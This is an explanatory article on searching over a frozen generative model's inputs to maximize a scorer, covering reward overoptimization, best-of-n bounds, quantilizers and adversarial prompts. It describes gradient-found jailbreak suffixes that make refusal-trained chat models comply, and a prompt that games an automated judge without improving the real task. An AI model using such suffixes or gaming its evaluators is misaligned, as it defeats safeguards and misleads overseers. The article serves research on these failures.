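# Exploits found by optimizing a model's conditioning input instead of its weights

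## What it means to search over a model's conditioning input

A generative model's conditioning input is whatever the trained model takes as given when it produces an output. Examples include the text a user types, the random noise from which an image model starts, and the total reward that some game-playing and robot-control models take as a target. An engineer who wants better outputs can leave the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) unchanged, add a scorer that rates each output, and search for the conditioning input that gets the highest rating. This sometimes improves the outputs, but sometimes the search finds an exploit, which is an input or output that raises the score without raising true quality, the thing the score is supposed to measure.

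In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) prompted Stable Diffusion v1.5 for an image of a fly. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it over many small steps. A method called Direct Noise Optimization adjusted both the starting noise and the fresh noise added at each later step to raise the picture's Aesthetic Score, a learned rating of how attractive it is. The weights and the prompt stayed the same. The resulting picture scored high but did not contain a fly.

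Over 45 animal prompts, the mean Aesthetic Score rose from 5.367 for ordinary pictures to 9.044 for pictures optimized with Direct Noise Optimization. Yet GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that served as judge, preferred the optimized picture in only 42.22% of pairs. With so few prompts, that is not far enough below half to show that the pictures got worse, but it does suggest that they got no better, at least in GPT-4o's judgment. GPT-4o was also instructed to mark down vibrant colors and heavy sharpening, which may have counted against the optimized pictures.

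### The problem in symbols

Write c for the conditioning input, y for the output, θ for the weights and r for the scorer. The search then has this form:

maximize over c: E[ r(y) ], with y drawn from p(y | c; θ)

Here p(y | c; θ) is the probability that the model produces y when given c, and E is the average over the model's own randomness. The model is "frozen", meaning that its weights θ stay fixed. Weight training has nearly the same formula, except that θ is the variable and c comes from ordinary inputs.

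*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compares weight training with noise optimization for images. Let M(z) be the picture that a diffusion model makes from noise z. Weight training adjusts the weights to raise the average reward r(M(z)) over random draws of z, while noise optimization searches for one z that makes r(M(z)) large. Because z determines the picture, noise optimization has no average to compute. The drawback is that each new picture needs its own search, which took about five minutes on one graphics processor in the tests by Zhai and colleagues, whereas retrained weights can be used for every later picture.

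Prompts fall somewhere in between. A company may search once for a good set of instructions and then use it on thousands of inputs, so an exploit in the instructions recurs with every use. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, treats weights, selection among outputs and prompts in one formal framework, which averages the score and the intended reward separately and optimizes only the score. Neither formula above includes true quality, so weight training can go wrong. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), a paper on training image models, describes runs in which reward scores rise while people judge the images to be worse. Overoptimization is the stage of a search when the score is still rising but true quality is falling.

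### Kinds of input and kinds of search

Conditioning inputs differ considerably in the range of values a search can try. In the table, a token is a word or piece of a word, an embedding is the vector that represents a token inside a language model, and a policy is a model that chooses actions.

| Conditioning input | What it is | Discrete or continuous | Dimensions | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
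| Text prompt | Instructions, examples or stored notes | Discrete | One choice from the vocabulary per token | Usually |
| Soft prompt | Free vectors in place of word embeddings | Continuous | Number of vectors × embedding width | No |
| Return target | Total reward for a policy to achieve | Continuous | 1 | Yes, as a number |
| Latent goal | A point in a learned vector space | Continuous | As many as the space has | No |
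| Guidance vector | An extra vector that steers each step of generation | Continuous | Size of the unfinished output, at every step | No |
| Noise | Random numbers that a diffusion model turns into a picture | Continuous | d for the starting noise; about T × d with the noise of all T steps | No |

The last row shows why the number of dimensions matters. With 50 steps, Tang and colleagues found that the score rose faster when they optimized the noise at every step than when they optimized only the starting noise. Optimizing the noise at every step also cannot lower the best attainable score, because optimizing only the starting noise is a special case of it.

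Being able to read a prompt is less of a safeguard than it seems. *Concept Deep Dive*, an overview of prompt optimization by the French AI company Mistral, notes that some automated searches over text produce strings that work well but make little intuitive sense. The effects of plain English prompts can also be surprising. Wahi points out that a one-line instruction may change a model's behavior substantially while a long addition does almost nothing.

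The most direct way to search is to follow the gradient. A computer works backwards from the score, through the scorer and the frozen model, to find how each number in c should change to raise the score. It changes c slightly in that direction and repeats. This method suits noise and soft prompts because they are continuous. If the gradient can't be computed through the scorer, for example because the scorer is only available through a company's interface, the searcher can estimate the gradient by making small random changes to c and observing how the score changes.

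Best-of-n sampling is a cruder method in which the model produces n outputs and the searcher keeps the one with the highest score. For a diffusion model whose image is determined entirely by its noise, this means choosing the best of n random noise vectors, so every candidate is an input the model might have received anyway. This limits how high the scores can go. On the animal prompts used by Zhai and colleagues, the best of 50 samples averaged 6.111, compared with 9.044 for the gradient search.

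When the conditioning input is text, a language model can write the revisions. Mistral describes one such loop, Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization, in which a model carries out a task under the current prompt, a model compares the results with those of the previous prompt, and a model then rewrites the prompt. The loop needs as few as three examples and no human labels, but each revision is judged by a language model with whatever blind spots that model has. Other prompt optimizers use evolutionary search or reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. *p1* (2026) presents prompt optimization as a lightweight alternative to changing weights.

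### How comparisons become a score

Many scorers are preference models, which learn from people's choices. Annotators look at two outputs for the same prompt, A and B, and pick the one they like better. The model assigns each output a number and converts the gap between the numbers into a probability, by a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

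Suppose the model scores A at 2 and B at 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 0.73. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. If the annotator picked A, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator picked B, the loss is 1.31, and the next update moves the two scores closer together. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores settle where they best predict the recorded choices.

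Scores of 102 and 101 would have given the same probability and the same losses. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a preference model's score has no natural zero. A more serious limitation is that the training comparisons only constrain the scores of outputs similar to those the annotators saw. The model also scores outputs unlike any of these, but no human choices support those scores.

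The formula also assumes that preferences fit on a single scale. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three numbers can reproduce their choices, because r(A) > r(B) > r(C) forces r(A) > r(C). The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists such cycles among the ways human preferences break the assumptions behind a single score. Preferences also change during labeling and depend on how the question is framed.

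*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026), an audit of image scorers, describes PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 as built on human preferences. LAION trained the second version of its Aesthetic Score, which is not a preference model in this sense, on ratings from 1 to 10. The data included 176,000 rated images from one collection, 15,000 logos and 250,000 photographs.

### How far a search has moved the model

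Researchers often want to know how different the outputs have become, apart from whether they have improved. The usual measure is the KL divergence between the new distribution of outputs, p, and the old one, q:

KL(p ‖ q) = E[ log( p(y) / q(y) ) ], with y drawn from p

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and it is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Suppose a model leaves the fly out of 1% of its fly pictures, and a new prompt raises that to 50%. Counting only whether the fly is missing, the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.99), or about 1.6 nats.

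The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the original model is given by log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used this formula for their experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. By this measure, 1,000 samples correspond to about 6 nats and 60,000 samples to about 10. Sixty times as many samples adds only about four nats, so selection stays close to the original model.

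Gao and colleagues advise against treating KL divergence as a universal measure of how hard someone has optimized. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for both optimization and overoptimization. A policy can drift in ways that don't affect the score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behavior a lot. For prompts, Wahi also notes that a limit on length gives no useful numerical limit on how far the outputs move. A search that ends in one noise vector produces one fixed picture, and the divergence of a single point from a continuous distribution is infinite, so work on noise uses substitutes such as how improbable the vector is.

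### Three ways the score can mislead

The search may move c into a region that the frozen model never met in training. Such an input is off-distribution, and the model's output for it is more or less arbitrary. *Improving black-box optimization in VAE latent space using decoder uncertainty* (Notin, Hernández-Lobato and Gal, 2021) illustrates this with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress objects into short codes and to decode them again. The autoencoder drew handwritten 3s, and the task was to find the code for the thickest valid 3, with thickness measured by the sum of the pixel values. An unconstrained search ends in white blobs. These blobs are very thick, so the pixel sum scores them correctly, but the search relied on the decoder to keep drawing 3s, which it no longer does far from its training data.

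Tang and colleagues trace some failures of noise optimization to the same cause. Their example of a bad input is the vector of all zeros. It is the most probable point of the Gaussian distribution the noise is drawn from, but random draws almost never land near it, because in high dimensions nearly all of them lie about √d from zero. The network was therefore not trained on such inputs and may make large errors on them. When Tang and colleagues optimized the noise for brightness under the prompt "black duck", the model produced a white duck within 50 steps.

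The output can also be off-distribution for the scorer. Gao and colleagues give the example of a preference model trained only on cases where longer answers were better. It learns to reward length, and keeps rewarding it long after extra length has stopped helping. They class this as extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The Aesthetic Score offers a rough check on how unusual an optimized picture is. When LAION ran the first version of its scorer on some 2.2 billion images with English captions, about 50,000 scored above 9, or roughly one in 40,000. Pictures produced by noise optimization scored 9.044 on average, which almost none of those images reached. The comparison is loose, because the noise experiments may well have used a later version of the scorer.

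Neither the input nor the output of an exploit has to look unusual. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that passed an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The explanations had picked up the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects, which was its actual job, did not change. Both the prompt and the explanations were ordinary text that the judge misjudged. Image scorers make errors of this kind too. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) finds that LAION's scorer rates anime and casual snapshots disproportionately high, and a search can exploit that by drifting towards ordinary anime images.

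Not every scoring error can be exploited. If a scorer adds 5 points to everything, the ranking stays the same and the search is unaffected. Purely random error reduces the gain from searching but doesn't eliminate it. Gao and colleagues work out the case in which the score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. When quality and noise vary equally, an output that scores 2 points above average is, on average, 1 point better, so a higher score still means higher expected quality. For true quality to fall as the score rises, there must be a different kind of error.

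The missing fly fits more than one of these descriptions. Zhai and colleagues attribute it to pictures unlike those the scorer was trained on. But the Aesthetic Score is computed from the picture alone, without the prompt, so an attractive picture of something else would deserve its high score. Adding a second scorer that checks the picture against the prompt would fix that omission. It would help less if the pictures had become so strange that neither scorer could rate them.

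### The generator between search and scorer

In all these cases, the search changes the generator's input, and the scorer receives only the generator's output. A search could also leave out the generator and change the scorer's input directly, such as the pixels of a picture or the words of an answer. That replaces maximizing r(G(c)) over the conditioning input c, where G is the generator and r is the scorer, with maximizing r(x) over any x the scorer accepts.

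Researchers who study image classifiers have searched over both pixels and the input codes of an image generator. To find out what a given neuron detects, they search for the image that activates it most strongly, using the activation as the score. Searching directly over pixels tends to produce what Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, call "fooling" images, which excite the neuron but look like nothing it learned to recognize. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) explains that pixels change slowly and independently of one another, which leaves fine, high-frequency patterns in place of objects. Nguyen and colleagues fed the classifier images from a generator trained to turn codes into realistic images, and searched over the codes with both networks frozen. The resulting images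 were recognizable, and the one for the lawn mower neuron even included the grass.

Nguyen and colleagues also clipped every number in the generator's input code to a range based on the codes of real images, which substantially improved the pictures. Even with clipping, how strongly a picture activated its target neuron was unrelated to how recognizable it was.

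## The view that a frozen model limits what search can exploit

On one view, a frozen model can only produce the kinds of output it learned from its training data, so a search over its conditioning input picks among familiar outputs and has little chance of finding a new way to fool the scorer. This view generalizes from cases like that of Nguyen and colleagues, who searched over an image generator's inputs and got a recognizable lawn mower because the generator had learned to draw recognizable things.

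*safety considerations for online generative modeling*, an essay on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, starts from the same contrast between searching over pixels and using an image generator. It applies the idea to a decision transformer, a policy trained on recordings of people doing a task, each labeled with its total reward. The user asks for a high total, and the policy acts like a person who achieved one. If nobody in the recordings knocked over a vase or cheated the scoring, the policy is unlikely to do so either, even if the scorer would reward it. However, the policy can't do much better than the best people it learned from. The essay presents this as an argument sketch, without much confidence, but other researchers have proved results that make parts of it precise.

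### Conditioning as reweighting

Suppose a policy has learned to imitate many runs of a task, some of which succeeded. Let π₀(a | s) be the probability that it takes action a in situation s when nobody asks for success. Let Q(s, a) be the chance that the run succeeds after that action, and V(s) the chance of success from s, averaged over the policy's own choices. Bayes' rule then gives its behavior when the user asks for success:

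p(a | s, success) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

For a language model, s is the text so far and a is the next token. Conditioning on success multiplies the probability of each action by Q/V, so an action with probability zero stays at zero. Since Q can't exceed 1, no action's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1/V(s). If the policy succeeds half the time from s, for example, no action can become more than twice as likely.

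Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proved that this reweighting is the exact solution to an optimization problem:

maximize over π: Σ_s d₀(s) Σ_a π(a | s) A(s, a)

subject to: Σ_s d₊(s) χ²(π(· | s) ‖ π₀(· | s)) ≤ Σ_s d₊(s) I(s)

The advantage of an action is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). The weight d₀(s) is how often the old policy visits s, and d₊(s) is the same frequency among successful runs. The top line estimates the gain in the success rate, ignoring that a new policy will get into different situations. The constraint limits how far the policy may move. Its χ² divergence is the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² under the old policy. I(s), which Russo calls action-influence, is the variance of Q(s, a) over the old policy's choices, divided by V(s)².

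The data determine the size of the limit, so nobody has to choose it, and the new policy moves exactly as far as the limit allows. By Bayes' rule, π/π₀ − 1 equals A/V, and the average square of A/V is the action-influence. The new policy's average advantage, divided by V, also equals the action-influence. So at every state the relative improvement equals the distance moved, and conditioning on success can never lower the success rate.

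Conditioning on success can, however, achieve almost nothing. In Russo's example, a policy plays two slot machines equally often, one paying out 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%. Conditioning on success raises the better machine's share from 0.5 to 0.505, which lifts the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, or 1% of the available improvement. The relative gain, the χ² divergence and the action-influence are all 0.0001. An engineer can at least see this failure without running the new policy, because the two policies are nearly identical.

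The χ² limit tightly restricts how much the probability of a rare action can increase. If the old policy chooses an action once in a million times, its probability can rise to about 0.1% under a χ² limit of 1, compared with about 9.5% under a KL limit of 1 nat. The χ² limit therefore looks like good protection against exploits, which are often rare.

But the limit is looser when success is rare. Suppose "success" means a score so high that only an exploit reaches it, and the policy produces the exploit in one run out of 10,000. Then V is 1/10,000, the exploit may become 10,000 times as likely, and the conditioned policy exploits the scorer every time. This is consistent with the theorem, because the success rate, as measured by the scorer, has risen from 0.01% to 100%. The argument in the Alignment Forum essay therefore holds only if the recordings contain practically no exploits or the requested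 score is one that honest runs also reach.

Russo analyzes a milder mismatch, in which the success criterion is related to true quality but isn't the same. The true gain is then √(Ĩ/I) × ρ times the gain from the right criterion, where Ĩ is the action-influence under the substitute criterion and ρ is the correlation between the two sets of advantages. A sharper criterion can help, but conditioning does harm if the correlation is negative.

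In Russo's illustration, 99 slot machines have an average payoff of 0.5 and swing between extremes, while one reliably pays around 0.9. If success means a payoff above 0.8, the reliable machine succeeds about 92% of the time and a typical erratic one about 30%, so conditioning favors the reliable machine. Raising the threshold to 0.99 lowers those success rates to about 1.5% and 6%, so conditioning favors the erratic machines and the average payoff falls.

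The theorem also assumes that the policy performs the Bayesian calculation exactly, but a trained model only approximates it. For text generation, where each token simply joins the text before it, Russo shows that an excess training loss of Δ changes the success rate by at most √(Δ/2), which is 10 percentage points when Δ is 0.02. The bound can be worse in environments with chance events, because the successful runs depended partly on luck that the policy can't reproduce.

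### The same reweighting through training

Companies that train language models on human preferences usually maximize the score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀:

maximize over π: E[ r(x) ] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The number β sets how much the penalty counts. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy is

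π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats for agents whose weights are out of reach, rewrites the objective as β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first part doesn't depend on π, and the second is best when π equals π*. In Bayesian terms, the original model is the prior and the exponentiated score is the evidence. Without the penalty, the best policy would be to produce the single highest-scoring text every time.

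Korbak and colleagues point out that discarding bad samples from a frozen model also amounts to sampling from a Bayesian posterior. This undermines part of the view. If penalized training and filtering can share a target distribution, then the original model's probabilities and the strength of the reweighting limit exploits, rather than the fixed weights, and both of those limits are available in training.

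Exponential reweighting is much riskier than conditioning on success because it has no cap of 1/V. With β at 0.1, a text that the scorer overrates by 2 points gets e²⁰ (about 485 million) times the weight it should have. The Alignment Forum essay recommends asking for a top percentile of past scores instead, because under exponential weighting a very high score can make an action common even if it was improbable in the training data. Korbak and colleagues accept that reward models have exploitable errors, but their result takes the score as given. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites a finding that explicit KL penalties yield a higher score for the same KL divergence, but no more true reward.

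### Inputs that training never covered

Bayes' rule determines what a model should do given a condition that occurred in its training data. For an off-distribution input, such as the all-zeros noise vector or a return target higher than any recorded return, the data contain no frequencies to reweight.

The Alignment Forum essay anticipates this objection and replies that the image generator DALL-E 2 still drew normal-looking pictures when people typed gibberish, and that GPT-3 answered nonsense with ordinary text. The essay calls this weak evidence. It is even weaker for input search, because people who type gibberish aren't selecting for anything, while a search tries many inputs and keeps the one that scores highest.

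Even a frozen model has bad outputs for a search to find. A language model's last step is a softmax, a function that turns any list of finite numbers into probabilities above zero. As Wahi notes, the model therefore gives some probability to every allowed string of finite length. An exploit can be extremely improbable but not impossible, so the useful question is how much a change of input can raise its probability.

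Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, measured this for single tokens. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for a prompt of up to ten tokens to put in front that would make a chosen token the model's top prediction for what came next. When the target was the passage's real next token, they succeeded over 97% of the time on each of three frozen models. They then drew targets evenly from the whole ranking, from most to least likely, and succeeded with 46% of them on Falcon-7b. A target's original rank had little effect on the length of the prompt it needed, and prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely.

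These experiments give the view some support, since the search found no prompt for more than half of the arbitrary targets. A better search might have succeeded on more of them, though, and one token is far easier to control than a full answer. The results do rule out using an output's ordinary probability to judge whether a prompt can produce it.

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a mixture of well-behaved and badly behaved components. Each sentence in the prompt that is likelier under a bad component increases that component's weight. If every sentence adds one nat to the log-odds, 14 sentences take a component from one in a million to about even odds. This Bayesian reweighting keeps behavior close to the original model's when the evidence is a common event, such as ordinary success, but it may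 not when someone searches for the evidence.

### How little selection moves the model

Best-of-n sampling avoids the problem of strange inputs, because every candidate comes from the model's usual distribution. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the formula Gao and colleagues used for its KL divergence is really an upper bound:

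KL(best-of-n ‖ original) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

The bound is exact only in the limit where no two samples coincide. It can be derived by ranking all possible outputs by score, with u as an output's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An ordinary sample has a uniform u, while the best of n samples has density n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, log n + (n − 1) × E[log u]. Since E[log u] is −1/n, this equals log n − (n − 1)/n.

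For n = 16, the bound on the divergence is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. The true divergence can be much lower when the model has only a few possible outputs. With two equally likely outputs, it never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however many samples the searcher draws. The gain in score can still be large. Beirami and colleagues show that the selected output beats an ordinary one at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 94% for 16 samples.

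The density n × uⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n, so selection can make an output at most n times as likely. If n is 16, an exploit that the model produces once in 10,000 samples will appear in at most 16 of every 10,000 selected outputs. If n is 10,000 and the exploit has the top score, the search will return it about 63% of the time.

Some safety researchers have proposed agents built around a cap like this. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces as an error-tolerant design. It ranks a trusted base policy's actions by score and samples from the top fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base policy, so expected harm can grow by at most the same factor. The forum post *when to use quantilization* explains that no other policy under the same cap gets a higher expected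 score. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) similarly shows that an agent that picks at random among all high-scoring states loses little on average, as long as few states have false scores.

These guarantees come from the cap on each output's probability. The KL bound alone gives a much weaker guarantee. Wahi gives an inequality by which moving the model by d nats changes the average scoring error by at most M × √(d/2), where M is the width of the range the errors lie in. At 1.84 nats this limit is 0.96M, so the average error could still change by almost the full width of the range.

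If the errors have no such range, even a tiny divergence can be enough to exploit them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies scorers with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that huge overestimates are not vanishingly rare. Suppose one output in a million wrongly scores 1,000 and the rest score about zero. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time diverges by only 0.08 nats, but its average score rises by 10. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed and independent of quality, selecting for ever higher scores eventually leaves true quality at its original average. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the same selection raises quality without limit.

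Experiments by Kwa and colleagues give the view more support. The scores from two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed. They also used a gradient-based search to find token strings that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, scored highly. The best string had a log-probability of about −1,340 nats under the language model Llama 2-chat, so sampling would almost never produce it. A policy that used the string 1% of the time would diverge from Llama 2-chat by more than 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 points of score.

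The gradient search found that string, which best-of-n would never have found. The cap of n applies to a search that draws n samples and stops. A prompt optimizer that picks the best of 16 rewrites, then rewrites the winner and picks again, raises the cap by a factor of 16 each round. After ten rounds the cap is 16¹⁰, about a trillion. The bound doesn't cover a gradient search over noise or soft prompts, because that search doesn't draw samples from the usual distribution.

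### How little a short prompt can hold

Another defense of the view is that the input is too small to hold much information. Each token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits, so a 20-token prompt holds at most about 312 bits, enough to store the answers to 312 yes-or-no questions. A soft prompt of 20 vectors, each with 4,096 numbers at 16 bits per number, holds about 1.3 million bits.

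Statistical learning theory turns this into a guarantee. If a search chooses among N possible prompts using n labeled examples, then with probability 1 − δ

error on new examples ≤ error on the n examples + √( (log N + log(1/δ)) / 2n )

For the 20-token prompt, log N is 216 nats. With δ at 5%, the margin is under 5 percentage points for 50,000 examples, but 33 points for 1,000 examples, which is a weak guarantee. For the soft prompt, the margin is about 300 points even with 50,000 examples, so the formula gives no information.

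Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, tested bounds of this kind on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. CLIP classifies a picture by picking the closest match among a set of prompts, one per class. Their search built each prompt one token at a time, always adding the token that gave the lowest training error. They also computed a tighter bound, which replaces log N with a measure of how improbable the prompts are under the language model LLaMA-7B, so that ordinary wording counts as simpler.

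| Dataset | How the prompts were made | Training error | Test error | Bound from counting prompts | Bound using LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Search | 2.3% | 2.8% | 12.8% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Search | 14.2% | 18.0% | 47.1% | 26.6% |
| OfficeHome | Search | 7.0% | 11.5% | 60.1% | 26.0% |
| ImageNet | By hand | 24.3% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 31.9% |

For comparison, an earlier bound for a network with trained weights allowed an ImageNet error of up to 93%. Akinwande and colleagues also randomly flipped some CIFAR-10 training labels. Training accuracy fell along with test accuracy, so the prompts had not memorized the false labels.

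The guarantee depends on having plenty of data. With 20 pictures per class from CIFAR-10, the searched prompts had a training error of 2.0% and a test error of 13.8%, but the bound from counting prompts was 167.5%, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) argues more generally that on small datasets, the number of possible prompts can make a bound meaningless unless it uses good prior information about which prompts are likely. Low capacity didn't produce the best classifier either, since a linear classifier trained on the same pictures reached a test error of 3.8% with no meaningful bound. The bounds are also valid only if CLIP never trained on the pictures used, which Akinwande and colleagues couldn't check because its training data aren't public.

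Their work covers only text prompts. They say soft prompts are harder to analyze because the vectors vary continuously and then pass through a nonlinear network. The argument from size is therefore weakest for noise and soft prompts, the inputs that suit gradient search.

Even for text, these bounds limit how much the score can differ between the examples used in the search and new examples, not how much it can differ from actual quality. In the CLIP experiments, the score was accuracy against the dataset's labels, so there was little room for score and quality to differ. But if the scorer has a systematic flaw, a prompt can exploit it without memorizing any examples. An instruction to use terms the judge favors takes perhaps ten tokens, or 156 bits, and the production system that Wahi describes gained 57 percentage points from picking up such vocabulary. In a case like this, a good generalization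 bound guarantees that the exploit will also work on new inputs.

Wahi calculates both possibilities exactly for a case with five possible outputs. The stand-in for a prompt can shift probability in only one fixed pattern, and only up to a limit. When the scorer overrates two rare, poor outputs, this restriction helps: the true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.60, while the best of 4,096 samples ends up at about 0.10. When the scorer overrates a worthless output that the model already produces half the time, the same restricted input lowers the true reward from 0.31 to 0.04 while moving the model by only about 0.44 nats.

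## The view that searching over inputs is an adversarial attack

A more pessimistic view is that searching over a conditioning input is an adversarial attack, meaning a search for inputs that make a network give a wrong output. The network under attack is the one that scores the pictures or text. Its input can be changed in many ways that raise the score without improving what the score should measure, and following the gradient is an efficient way to find these changes. An engineer who only wants a better picture or answer still runs the same computation as an attacker.

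A short calculation shows why the gradient is so effective. Let x be the d numbers that the scorer r reads, and let g be the gradient of the score at x. For a small change δ,

r(x + δ) ≈ r(x) + Σᵢ gᵢ δᵢ

Suppose every δᵢ is either +ε or −ε. If the signs match those of the gradient, the score rises by ε × Σ|gᵢ|. If the signs are random, the score typically moves by only ε × √(Σ gᵢ²), and it is as likely to fall as to rise. When the gᵢ are all about the same size, matching the signs moves the score about √d times as far as choosing them randomly. For a color picture of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528, so the factor is about 388. A scorer can therefore be stable under random noise and still be vulnerable to a search. Adversarial images exploit this vulnerability by making changes too slight for a person to notice that cause a classifier to name the wrong object.

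If a frozen generator G produces x from c, the chain rule gives the score's gradient with respect to c as Jᵀg, where g is the score's gradient with respect to x and the matrix J records how much each output number changes with each input number. Multiplying by Jᵀ removes any part of g that lies in a direction the generator can't move its output. People who trust the frozen model expect this to also remove directions that raise the score without improving the output, while people who see the search as an attack expect many of them to remain. The same disagreement arises when a classifier's gradient steers a diffusion model during generation.

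### From pictures to text

Text is made of discrete tokens, so it can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. The usual workaround is to write each token as a list with a 1 at its own place in the vocabulary and a 0 everywhere else. The gradient of the loss with respect to that list has one entry per token in the vocabulary, and swapping token a for token b changes the loss by roughly the entry for b minus the entry for a. A single backward pass is therefore enough to rank every possible replacement. The ranking is rough because a swap is a large change, so the search runs the model on the most promising candidates and keeps one that actually lowers the loss.

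*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes how AutoPrompt, a 2020 method by Shin and colleagues, used gradients this way to find prompts that help a frozen language model with a task. A year earlier, Wallace and colleagues had used much the same method to attack models, finding short token sequences that trigger a chosen kind of misbehavior regardless of the text around them (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, *Reward Under Attack*, 2026).

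In 2023 Zou and colleagues turned it on chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. Their search looks for an adversarial suffix s, a string of tokens that follows the request x:

minimize over s: −log p(y* | x, s)

Here y* is the opening of a reply that complies. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) reports that, with enough iterations, these attacks succeeded 100% of the time on the open model Vicuna-7B and 88% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. A suffix found on one model often worked on others.

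The weights never changed, so this is good evidence that a frozen model can produce outputs that its training had made very unlikely. It is weaker evidence about inputs that score well without achieving the goal. The score is the probability of a particular opening, and the attacker wants that opening. A high score fails to meet the attacker's goal only when the model begins to comply and then writes nothing useful. Cakar and colleagues note that the method assumes the first few tokens determine the rest.

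Later work has made the attacks easier to run. Cakar and colleagues developed a continuous version of the search that ran 33 times as fast as the original and succeeded more often. Other researchers use language models to write and revise the attacks, which requires no gradients. Larger models withstood the suffixes that Cakar and colleagues tried, but the team had limited computing power, and an attacker with more might do better.

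### Why soft prompts drift away from language

A soft prompt avoids the problem of swaps. The language model GPT-2 Large has about 50,000 word embeddings in a space of 1,280 dimensions. A gradient search for a soft prompt can stop anywhere between these embeddings, and the objective doesn't reward it for staying close to one.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how little the nearest words reveal. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 Large on five classification tasks, with a penalty for moving away from the embeddings of a text they had chosen:

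minimize over p: task loss(p) + γ × ‖p − E(text)‖² / L

E(text) is the chosen text represented as embeddings, L is its length in tokens, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The experiments used 62 texts unrelated to the tasks, including instructions for other tasks and sentences from a large text collection. On movie-review sentiment, the average accuracy was 91.9% with the penalty and 92.4% without it, and the words nearest to the soft prompt matched the chosen text almost perfectly. One prompt sorted news stories by topic with 89.2% accuracy, although its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Texts that correctly described the task did no better than irrelevant ones.

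Khashabi and colleagues give two reasons. First, infinitely many vectors share the same nearest word, so a whole region of soft prompts translates into the same text. Second, the many layers above the prompt can turn small differences within that region into very different behavior. In line with this, the loss in accuracy shrank from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.2% in the largest. The researchers warn that a company could use a soft prompt that ranks job applicants unfairly and show its customers a harmless translation of it.

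Translating a trained soft prompt into real tokens usually fails. Replacing each vector with the nearest token loses much of the performance, which Cakar and colleagues call the "projection gap". PEZ, the method of Wen and colleagues, narrows this gap by keeping both a soft prompt and a version made of real tokens. At every step it finds the tokens nearest to the soft prompt's vectors, computes the gradient for those tokens, and applies that gradient to the soft prompt. Small updates accumulate until a vector is closer to a different token. On movie-review sentiment, GPT-2 Large reached 80.8% with a bare template, about 88% with a PEZ prompt and 93.4% with a soft prompt, so real tokens kept a little over half of the soft prompt's gain.

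Wen and colleagues also searched for prompts that would reproduce a given picture. They scored each prompt by how closely CLIP matched it to the target, then gave the resulting prompt to Stable Diffusion and used a larger CLIP model to compare the generated pictures with the original. Longer prompts kept improving the score, but the pictures were best at around 16 tokens. Soft prompts, which are free vectors rather than real tokens, did much worse. On one set of web pictures, eight free vectors led to a similarity of 0.408, against 0.697 for eight PEZ tokens, although Stable Diffusion shares its text encoder with the CLIP model used in the search. This looks like the failure that the adversarial view predicts, but the search didn't involve Stable Diffusion, so nothing in it favored prompts that worked with that model.

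### Strange prompts that really work

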